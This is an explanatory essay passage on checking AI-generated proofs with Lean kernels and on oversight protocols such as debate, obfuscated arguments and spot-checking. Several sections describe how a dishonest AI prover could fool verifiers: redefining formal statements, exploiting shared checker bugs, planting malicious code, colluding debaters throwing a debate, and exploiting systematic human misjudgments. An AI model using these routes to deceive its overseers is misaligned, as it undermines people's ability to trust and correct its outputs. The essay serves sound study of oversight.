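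Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, goes further and holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand why it is true. By this standard, Kempe's readers may have had weaker justification than people who trust a well-tested program. But reliability is hard to judge from outside. Simon's colleagues can test him only on theorems they can follow, and he might be less reliable on the others.

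An AI company that asked people to accept a theorem just because its model had produced it would be asking for the kind of trust given to Simon, the fictional mathematician whose colleagues accept his word as proof. A machine-checked proof, by contrast, has every step tested by a separate and much simpler program. Kenny Easwaran argued in 2009 that mathematicians want proofs to be "transferable", meaning that an expert reader can convince herself without trusting the author. A machine-checked proof has this property because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check, although few people could verify the proof by reading it. The four-color theorem was checked this way in 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof checker Coq.

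### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts as the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

and extends to complex numbers where this sum has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below a million, for example, and there are 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in such predictions grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

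On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions. Alpöge published a four-page note on alpo.ge instead of an ordinary paper. In it, he called the argument "incredibly long" and promised to do his best to understand it and write it properly. The proof was a library of Lean code with 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 24 years of full-time work.

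Computers checked the proof in about a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files had compiled by November 21 and that Lean's own checker had accepted every one. An independently written checker, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results depend. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran similar tests. HeadTopics reports that on his machine nanoda accepted the proof in under 28 minutes and another checker, con-leche, in just over three.

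The organizations that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced the same day that they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet, as ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports.

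A second proof appeared at almost the same time. The mathematician Ravi Vakil published a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, and said that people had written it without AI. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, another mathematician had spent months examining it, but many specialists preferred to withhold judgment because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed. Within two days, mathematicians were more confident in a proof that none of them had read than in one written for them to read. Members of the Lean community began to discuss how to translate Masullo's manuscript into code.

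The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not recognized either proof. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Two results about the limits of computation

The other two cases come from complexity theory. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerns 3-SAT, a central NP problem. The problem is to decide whether some choice of yes or no for each variable satisfies every rule in a list. The rules resemble those for the shop's rota, except that each one joins three conditions with "or". Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is that for some constant c greater than zero, every method needs about 2<sup>cn</sup>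 steps. Researchers had used it to derive limits on many other problems.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a 67-page paper with an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic followed with its own paper. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 to a power that grows no faster than a constant times

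n log log n / √(log n).

For any positive c, this power is smaller than cn once n is large enough, which is enough for a refutation. But the advantage appears only when n is very large. If the unstated constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the power would not fall to n/2 until there were 2<sup>256</sup> variables, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. Nobody could test the claim by timing the algorithm on problems of that size, so people have to rely on the proof.

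OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the one in its paper. Someone who trusts only the machine check has reason to believe that the hypothesis is false, but not that the paper's exact formula is right. Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself, but it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

The remaining result concerns a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The *determinant* of a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its *permanent* is ad + bc. For a 30-by-30 table, each is a sum of about 2.7 × 10<sup>32</sup> products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant with roughly nine thousand multiplications, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the permanent. *VP* is the class of formulas, such as the determinant, that a computer can evaluate with a polynomial number of additions and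 multiplications. *VNP* is a larger class that includes the permanent. Valiant conjectured that the two classes differ, which would mean that no such shortcut exists for the permanent.

On November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP differs from VNP, both with Lean versions, according to Root.cz (2026). Three independently written checkers had accepted Anthropic's. Since the result rules out every possible shortcut, no example can confirm it. Mathematicians have tested the Riemann hypothesis by calculating vast numbers of zeros of the zeta function, and all of them were where Riemann expected, but the evidence that VP differs from VNP depends much more on the proofs.

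### How quickly understanding followed

| Result | Machine check | Accounts for people | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | Several checkers accepted the original and a shorter version | Drafts of 265 to 1,687 pages, with substantial help from AI | No complete independent review by December 1 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis false | OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound | Papers from both companies, and two simpler ones within days | Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams were to study the proof with OpenAI |
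| VP differs from VNP | Three checkers accepted Anthropic's proof | Papers from both companies | No full review on public record in late November |

The complexity theorists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs about the Exponential Time Hypothesis by October 28, three days after the date on OpenAI's paper. According to Computational Complexity, they aimed for simplicity and did not try to match the best running time. The geometric explanation of the Jacobian counterexample took four days.

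The Riemann proof is taking longer to understand, although it was quickly shortened. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Both prove the same results as the original, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), so most of the original's length came from the way Claude and Alpöge had written it. Alpöge had already admitted that "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard. At ten seconds a line, even the shortest version would take a little over five working weeks to read.

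*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components. The hard part is an arithmetic estimate that limits the size of certain sums over prime numbers. The other parts show that a zero in the wrong place would push those sums over the limit. Lean has checked these other parts separately, with the estimate as an assumption, so a mathematician can study them first. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says that one of the central ideas is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In its simplest form, the idea is that a positive whole number below 1,000 can't be divisible by 1,000.

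The shorter accounts written for people do not fully prove the estimate. In the version of November 22, Rubinstein derives the Riemann Hypothesis from a central inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but states that it omits the arithmetic bound it needs. Root.cz describes two much longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that follow the argument step by step. AI systems did much of the work on both, so these reconstructions also need checking, and prose is harder to check by machine than Lean code.

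### What mathematicians found missing

Interviewers had been asking mathematicians for about a year and a half how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Lean had verified but nobody could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* collects answers from before Alpöge's announcement. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison would not personally count 20 billion unreadable tokens (pieces of text) of Lean as a proof. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said he does mathematics to understand and would ask the AI how it solved the problem. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thought high confidence in such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, since researchers could then take it apart and study it.

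Litt said that people might fail to understand a proof because it is badly explained or because it is too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime. The evidence so far fits the first reason better. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that OpenAI's papers on a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis were horribly written, but a few weeks later he said he had condensed the 49-page argument into half a page, according to Superinteressante. Nobody has yet condensed the hard estimate in Alpöge's proof, which seems to draw on half a century of number theory and may never have a short explanation.

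A person who spends years on a problem learns which approaches fail, why they fail and which steps matter most, and some of this reaches the reader even if the author never spells it out. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this the "penumbra" around a proof, and a machine-made proof can pass every check without it. Tao divides mathematical work into generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. According to Superinteressante, he thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't do the other three alone.

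These complaints concern what people can do with the theorem next. Mathematicians hope that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis will supply methods for other problems, but a list of approved steps may not reveal those methods. An engineer who only needs the theorem to be true loses much less. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of principles by mathematicians, states that proofs both give the highest degree of certainty and impart understanding. Until 2026, a new proof usually gave its readers both.

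### What people still have to read

In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When someone applies this function to a proof of A, the checker confirms that the types match and accepts the result as a proof of B. A large proof has a huge number of these steps. Programs called tactics find many of them, and AI systems can now write the rest. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describes the design as a small trusted *kernel* that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel checks each step the same way, whether it came from a professor, a tactic or a dishonest AI.

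The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that every even number between 4 and 1,000 is the sum of two primes, but types the limits in the wrong order. No number is both above 1,000 and below 4, so the statement can't have a counterexample, and the kernel will correctly accept a one-line proof that shows nothing about primes.

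The Riemann Hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Mathlib: if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even number, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition about 1 is needed because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib uses a stand-in, just as it sets 1/0 equal to 0, and the condition keeps the stand-in from affecting the hypothesis. A reader who didn't know this convention could easily misjudge a formal statement.

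Loeffler and Stoll had published this formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could shape it. This matters because a dishonest prover could define a different function, name it "zeta" and prove something easy about it. Sutherland used a comparison tool to confirm that the proof concerned Mathlib's own definition. People therefore had to read only the few lines of the statement and the definitions behind them, while the machine could check the other 17 million lines.

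noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists two more things to look for. A file can contain unproved assumptions, which Lean lists on request. It can also contain shortcuts, such as a placeholder that stands in for a missing proof, or a command that hands part of the checking to less trusted software. Rubinstein found that Alpöge's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. By contrast, when the organization Axiom Math announced an extension of the proof on November 29, its version assumed three outside theorems as additional axioms. Root.cz points out that somebody still has to confirm that these match the published theorems exactly.

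### Who verifies the verifier?

Yampolskiy raises a more general objection in a 2017 paper on the theory of verifiers. Someone who relies on a proof relies on whoever or whatever checked it, and the checker could be wrong. A second verifier could check the first, but the second would need a third, and so on endlessly. He applies this to mathematicians, communities of experts, computer programs and superintelligent machines, and concludes that a proof is verified only relative to some verifier, never absolutely.

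Yampolskiy is right that the regress rules out complete certainty, but each step can still leave much less to check. People can inspect a kernel of several thousand lines instead of a proof of 17 million, and they can study that kernel for years and use it to check thousands of other proofs. His argument also applies to proofs that people understand, because a mathematician who follows every line can still miss a gap, as Kempe's readers did.

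Kernels do contain mistakes. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker for Lean written in Lean itself, and cites a public list of critical bugs in Rocq, the proof checker formerly named Coq. In 2013, researchers derived a contradiction in Coq by combining a flaw in its test for whether definitions terminate with an axiom that many users had thought safe. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a dishonest prover could have used it to "prove" false statements. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs too.

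The usual defense is to write the kernel several times. Lean (2026), a presentation on the project, lists versions in C++, Rust and Lean, and invites anyone to submit another. If two versions disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that running either one alone might not have revealed. If three checkers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their errors were independent, the chance of all three accepting it would be one in a billion. In practice, programmers implementing the same rules may make the same mistake, and a capable AI system could search the published code of all three for a shared weakness.

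The software around the kernel is a further risk. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so malicious code in a proof could spoil the verification or even delete files. A participant in a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025) says that when someone proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, users quickly found many ways to cheat it. For the Riemann proof, the reviewers therefore converted the library into a file that contains only definitions and proofs and can't run any commands, and gave that file to the independent checkers. ENTER.CO reports that a separate rebuild, on a computer with no network connection, reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the file exactly.

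Some checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Mint, citing the joint statement, names con-leche and con-ron, while ENTER.CO names con-leche and nanoda. Such a proof is valuable because it covers mistakes that tests haven't revealed. But the proof must itself be checked, and Gödel showed that a consistent logic like Lean's can't prove its own consistency. So if a checker accepts everything that Lean's logic can prove, a proof that it never accepts a falsehood has to assume something that Lean's logic can't prove.

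Understanding AI writes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. But there could also be an error in the formal statement, which no checker would catch. If the chance of such an error were 1 in 10,000, it would stay 1 in 10,000 no matter how many perfect checkers were used. To reduce it, somebody who knows what the zeta function is would have to reread the few lines of the statement.

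## Can weak checkers still succeed when answers depend on human judgment?

A tenant who asks an AI system whether a long lease is fair can't look up a definition of fairness the way anyone who doubts the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis can look up the definition of the zeta function. Fairness depends on what a sensible person would say about each clause, and nobody can write out that person's judgment as a list of logical steps. The classical theorems are about checking exact computations, so they don't apply directly to the tenant's question.

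Complexity theorists model this kind of judgment, or a database such as the web, as an *oracle*, a function that people can query but not inspect. Given a clause, the oracle answers "fair" or "unfair" without showing how it decided. Deciding whether a whole lease is fair then becomes a computation that sends the oracle many questions and combines the answers. Each question takes up an expert's time, so a useful check would let the verifier ask far fewer questions than the computation does. *How to Avoid Debate* gives the example of training a language model to write contracts, where an expert would have to read a whole contract to produce a single piece of feedback.

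### Why the sum-check method fails

Suppose the owner of the shop with the Monday rota adds a rule that the manager must be happy with the combination of Bob and Cal. Let O(x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>) be 1 if she is happy and 0 if she is not. She can easily judge having both of them in, only one, or neither. But at the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier has to evaluate the rules at random numbers such as x<sub>2</sub> = 7 and x<sub>3</sub> = 3. These values don't describe a possible rota, so the manager can't judge them.

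The verifier could ask her about all four real combinations and fit a polynomial to her answers. If she objects only to having both men in, then O(x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>) = 1 − x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>, and O(7, 3) = −20. But this means asking her every question she could answer, which the protocol was supposed to avoid. If her opinion depended on 100 yes-or-no details instead of two, there would be 2<sup>100</sup> questions.

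A proof method *relativizes* if it still works when the computation, the prover and the verifier can all query any oracle. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and Guan and colleagues note that its multi-prover counterpart, MIP = NEXP, doesn't either. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, claims that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The team means this as a rule of thumb for cases where people judge the answers. It applies much less strongly to machine-checked proofs, where the checker can examine every step.

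The problem disappears if the oracle itself is a polynomial of low degree and can answer questions like O(7, 3). For this case, *How to Avoid Debate* presents a protocol in which the verifier queries the oracle only once. Any database can be put in this form, but someone trustworthy would have to supply the values at the meaningless points, and each value can depend on every entry in the database. To do the same for a lawyer's opinions, someone would need her view of every possible clause.

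### When every judgment has to be checked

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no succinct argument can cover every computation that queries a random oracle, whose answers follow no pattern. This is because some computations depend on every answer.

Suppose a lease has 1,000 clauses and is fair only if every clause is fair. One clause lets the landlord keep the deposit for any reason, but an AI system claims that all 1,000 are fair. It can answer honestly about the other 999. A lawyer who reads 60 clauses at random has a 94 per cent chance of missing the bad one, and she would have to read 950 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If her judgments followed no pattern, a verifier could learn nothing about this clause from her opinions of the others. Questioning the AI system more cleverly wouldn't help either, because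 only the lawyer's judgment of that clause could expose the lie.

A real lawyer's judgments do follow patterns. If she accepts a month's notice in one lease, she will probably accept it in another. The theorem does not rule out an efficient check that uses these patterns, but its designer would need to know the patterns and how often they fail.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second AI system that argues for the opposite answer. Suppose the lease has ten parts, each with ten sections of ten clauses. A debate about it could go as follows:

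1. The first AI claims that the lease is fair, and the second claims that it is not.
2. The second AI names a part that it says is unfair, such as part 4. The first replies that all ten sections of part 4 are fair.
3. The second AI names section 7 of that part. The first replies that all ten of its clauses are fair.
4. The second AI names clause 3 of that section.
5. The lawyer reads that one clause. If it is fair, the first AI wins, and if it is unfair, the second wins.

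The lawyer has to judge only the clause the second AI picks, instead of all 1,000. If any clause is unfair, the second AI can point the lawyer to it, and if they are all fair, it loses whichever one it picks.

The method also works when clauses interact. A clause that lets the landlord raise the rent every month might be tolerable on its own, and so might one that stops the tenant from leaving for five years, but together they would trap the tenant. A thousand clauses form 499,500 pairs, far too many for a lawyer to consider, but the second AI only has to name one harmful pair.

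Some claims alternate between "every" and "some", as in chess. One example is "Whatever dispute the landlord starts, the tenant has some reply that leads to an acceptable result." The AI attacking the claim chooses the dispute, the AI defending it chooses the reply, and they take turns until they reach a definite outcome. With 20 choices of ten options each, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, but the debate follows only one, and the lawyer judges only its outcome. If both sides play perfectly, the side whose claim is true wins.

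Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a game of this kind, so a polynomial-time judge can decide any of them by watching a debate between two perfect players. Unlike the single-prover theorem, this result still holds when the judge consults an oracle, because the debate always ends in a real question, such as "is this outcome acceptable?", and never requires a value like O(7, 3).

But the judge now has to rely on one of the debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* lists three assumptions: the two models have the right incentives to debate, they are equally able, and one of them is truthful. If the second AI is weaker, it may overlook the bad clause. If the two are cooperating, the second AI can name a harmless clause and lose on purpose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that training each debater to win would give it a reason to expose the other's lies, since they did not expect AI systems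 to be truthful by nature. This works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Guan and colleagues object that people most need such checks when they don't know whether they can trust any AI model.

### Debaters with limited time

Real AI systems can't search 10<sup>20</sup> sequences to find perfect play. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras presented *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater needs to do only a feasible amount of work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reports that if a procedure would reach the correct answer by asking a person T questions, a suitable debate can settle the answer with a constant number of questions, however large T is. The honest debater needs at most on the order of T log T steps, even if its opponent uses vastly more.

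A simple version of the idea works by repeated halving. Two AI systems each work through a million-step procedure, predicting what a person would say at every step, and reach different results. The judge asks both for their working at the halfway point. If they agree there, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. After 20 halvings, the judge has found a single step where the two start from the same place and reach different results, and a person judges that step.

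This makes lying harder than refuting a lie, but only if the work divides into steps that a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a 2020 account of debates between people, doubt that most expert knowledge divides this way. They write that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident about far more questions than they could settle with an explicit argument a layperson could follow. A radiologist might correctly identify a tumor in a scan because she has looked at thousands of scans, yet may have no chain of simpler claims to offer. A trained neural network could likewise learn to give correct answers from many examples without having such a chain to offer.

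### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano also found that a dishonest debater can often cheat by building an argument that contains a fatal error, without knowing where the error is. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Suppose nobody knows the primes, and the question is whether the number is itself prime. The honest debater runs a fast test which shows that it isn't, and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. Such a test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime and relies on the fact that any other number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. It picks some value X below the square root and makes two claims:

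- the number has no prime factor up to X;
- the number has no prime factor between X and the square root.

Exactly one of these claims is false. With a small number such as 8,051, which is 83 × 97, the honest debater could try every possible factor up to 89. If X were 50, it would quickly find that the second claim is false. But with a 600-digit number, the honest debater can't tell which claim to attack. If it could reliably choose the false one, it could keep halving the range until it found a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to factor such numbers. It can only say that one of the claims is wrong and that it doesn't know which, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

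Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the two arguments look different. The honest debater could point out that a mistake in its proof would be much easier to find than a factor of the number. They had more trouble with everyday physics questions, such as what happens to a ball on a string. They believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and that people could not distinguish these from honest ones. The honest arguments often required the judge to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

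Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. If neither debater knows which, the honest critic can only say that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps has a 2 per cent chance of finding the error. A correct argument of the same length would look the same to this judge if a dishonest critic insisted that it contained a mistake somewhere. To tell the two apart, the judge would have to check nearly all the steps, which would make the debate unnecessary.

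The lease example was different because the second AI had read the lease and could name the bad clause. Doubly-efficient debate also avoids the problem when both sides agree on the procedure beforehand and the honest debater can carry out all of it. The problem arises when a model reaches the answer by a shorter route, such as a learned intuition, and its opponent presents a long argument that the intuition doesn't help to check.

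This greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano write that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can essentially trust only conclusions in a class called *MA*. In an MA proof, the prover sends one certificate and the verifier may toss coins while checking it, so debate would add little to an ordinary certificate. They conclude that an argument is trustworthy if it is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw in it, or if it stays correct unless it has many flaws, but they believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

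### Estimating instead of pointing

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with *prover-estimator debate*. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true but doesn't have to identify which one is false. The prover can challenge a probability as wrong, and the debate then moves to that subclaim.

For the argument with one false step in 1,000, the estimator could rate every step as 99.9 per cent likely to be true. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, so the judge has no reason to accept the argument. The prover doesn't know where the error is either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is too low.

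A correct argument can fail in the same way. If all 1,000 steps are true, each should get a probability of 100 per cent, so an estimate of 99.9 per cent is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. A judge would struggle to detect that error at any one step, but repeated across all the steps it lowers the final figure from 100 per cent to 37. The method therefore needs a *stability* condition. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a protocol with this condition, which it defines as the requirement that small variations in the input probabilities don't affect the result much. If the argument needed only most of the 1,000 steps to be true, an error of a tenth of a point at each step would make no difference.

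According to the sketch, the protocol returns no answer on an unstable question, so instability doesn't lead to a false one. In the terms used for other proof systems, instability reduces completeness but not soundness. The sketch acknowledges that a tool that rarely gives false answers but returns no answer on most important questions would still be of little use.

### Spot-checking a single prover

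In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi removed the second debater. Their protocols instead assume that a few wrong judgments can't change the result. A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. An answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the computation actually asked, so an early mistake that changes later questions counts only once.

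Their most efficient protocol for this case has four steps:

1. The prover goes through the whole procedure, lists every question for the human expert with the answer it expects, and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list.
2. The prover gives a succinct argument that it has a list matching the fingerprint, that the procedure would ask exactly these questions, and that these answers lead to the claimed result.
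3. The verifier picks some positions in the list at random, and the prover reveals the question and answer at each.
4. The expert answers the same questions, and the verifier rejects the claim if any answer differs.

The second step stops the prover from filling the list with easy questions, such as whether a blank page is fair. This step involves no human judgment, because the verifier only checks that the procedure follows from the answers on the list.

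Suppose a false result would need more than 5 per cent of the answers to be wrong. A random position then exposes the lie with probability more than 0.05, and 60 random positions all miss it with probability less than

0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.046.

The expert therefore has a better than 95 per cent chance of catching the prover after 60 judgments, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. After 90, the chance of missing the lie falls below 1 per cent. How much checking this saves depends entirely on how many wrong answers a lie requires.

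| Wrong answers that a lie needs, out of a million | Judgments for a 95 per cent chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 200,000 (20 per cent) | 14 |
| 50,000 (5 per cent) | 59 |
| 10,000 (1 per cent) | 299 |
| 1,000 (0.1 per cent) | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

The fingerprint and the succinct argument rely on cryptography that a powerful AI system might break. *How to Avoid Debate* also presents a protocol that is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. In this protocol, if the questions come in layers, each depending on answers from earlier layers, the number of judgments grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

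Chen and her co-authors argue that robustness is a natural assumption when people are the judges, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust by rephrasing the question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Asking more people protects against careless mistakes, but it may not make a lie easier to catch. If one lawyer judges each of the 1,000 clauses, a prover that hides one unfair clause has to falsify 1 answer in 1,000. If five lawyers judge every clause and the majority decides, the prover has to falsify 3 answers in 5,000. The proportion falls from 0.1 to 0.06 per cent, so a spot check would need more judgments than before. The PCP format solves a similar problem by spreading the effect of any error over a whole proof, but this requires turning every step into arithmetic,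 which nobody can do with a lawyer's opinion. Chen and her co-authors leave open the problem of when redundancy would produce the robustness they need.

### Rewinding the prover

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues applied their rewinding method to robust computations, which gave a more efficient protocol that doesn't rely on codes. The verifier restores the AI model's saved state before asking each question about the model's list of answers. After a one-time step to process the description of the procedure, the verifier's work depends on ε and the length of the input and output, but hardly at all on the size of the computation.

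Barnes and Christiano had used a similar idea in their debates. Dishonest debaters made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The rules therefore let an opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy didn't know how the debate had continued, so a dishonest debater had to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself.

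Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. In place of a human expert, they used a small neural network that is given only six pixels of an image and guesses the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. The computation ran this network on many random sets of six pixels from one image and reported whether more than half of the guesses agreed with a proposed digit. If 81 per cent of the guesses agree, about 31 per cent of them would have to change to reverse the result. The result for a typical image in the experiment was about this robust.

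The researchers increased the number of guesses from 256 (2<sup>8</sup>) to about 67 million (2<sup>26</sup>). The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries throughout, and its chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion. If a person needed a minute for each judgment, 76 judgments would take about an hour and a quarter, while 67 million would take almost 128 years without a break. The saving in computing time was smaller because looking up the network's stored answers took almost no time. The verifier was faster than counting all the guesses only above about seven million guesses, and the prover took about 60 times as long as the count.

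Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy test. They used only images whose result would stay the same even if an eighth of the answers changed. They also chose the pixels at random, whereas in the experiment that accompanied the original debate proposal, two opposing agents chose which pixels to reveal. Most importantly, the verifier didn't need a prover, because it could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many guesses itself. The protocol is necessary only when the procedure does more with the answers than count them, or uses some answers to choose later questions. The experiment measures how much work the method takes, but it doesn't show that any useful task is robust enough for it.

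### Which questions survive a few wrong judgments?

No study has measured how many real tasks meet the condition, and *How to Avoid Debate* lists this as a question for future experiments. Even without a study, it is clear enough whether some tasks meet it.

| Question | What could reverse the answer |
|---|---|
| Do most of these 10,000 reviews praise the product? | Hundreds or thousands of misread reviews, unless the result is close |
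| Is this translation of a novel accurate on the whole? | Mistakes about many passages |
| Did this company break any of these laws? | One document |
| Is this lease free of traps? | One clause |
| Does this patient have cancer? | One biopsy, which everybody can identify |

Questions about averages and majorities tend to be robust unless the result is close. If 51 per cent of the reviews praise the product, errors in slightly more than 1 per cent of the judgments can reverse the answer. Whether a procedure is robust can therefore depend on the reviews it is applied to.

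One piece of evidence can often prove that something bad exists, so a yes is easier to check than a no. Guan and colleagues describe training a language model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and identify which laws the company has broken. If the answer is that the company broke a law, the model can produce the memo that proves it, and an expert only has to read that memo. If the answer is that the company broke no laws, an expert who samples 60 pages from a thousand will probably miss a single incriminating page. Yes and no answers to an NP problem differ in the same way, except that here a person judges the evidence.

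A single decisive judgment is not hard to check if everyone knows which one it is. When a diagnosis depends mainly on one biopsy, a second pathologist can look at the same slide. A careful reader would go straight to that slide, because spot-checking would waste most of the effort on the patient's other records.

The verifier also has to know how robust the procedure is before deciding how many judgments to sample. In the MNIST test, the researchers were able to calculate this exactly only because they had all the answers. Somebody who could sample only 60 judgments would have to estimate it, and could be badly wrong. If the verifier assumes that a lie needs 5 per cent of the answers to be wrong, but 0.1 per cent is enough, 60 samples have about a 94 per cent chance of missing it.

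People can sometimes change the question to make it more robust. An editor might ask whether at least 95 per cent of a translation's sentences are accurate instead of whether every sentence is. Checking a sample of sentences can distinguish a perfect translation from one with mistakes in a tenth of its sentences. This compromise is reasonable for a novel but not for the dosage instructions on a medicine.

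### When the judge is wrong

All of these methods treat the oracle's answer as the standard. Irving explains that the theory of debate starts from a procedure that would give a safe answer if people could carry it out in full, with a human judgment at each step. The protocol only reduces the work required. If the full procedure would give a wrong answer, an honest AI system will correctly prove that wrong answer.

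The method can tolerate occasional mistakes by the human expert. Suppose the questions don't depend on one another, and the correct result would survive errors in up to 5 per cent of the answers. An expert who is wrong about 3 per cent would still reach the correct result. For a prover to support a false result, more than 5 per cent of its answers must differ from the truth, so more than 2 per cent must differ from the expert's. The verifier then has to sample 149 judgments for a 95 per cent chance of exposing the false result, compared with 59 if the expert makes no mistakes.

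Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If lawyers regularly misread a certain kind of indemnity clause, an AI system could draft a lease in which a tenth of the clauses are of that kind. The prover would report that the lawyer finds them fair, and she would confirm it every time, so even checking all 1,000 clauses would not reveal the problem. Asking five lawyers would not help if all five had learned the same misreading. Irving notes that both his institute's work on debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes that human judgments, which a model may simulate, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that matter. Researchers can test this assumption only on questions whose answers they can find another way.

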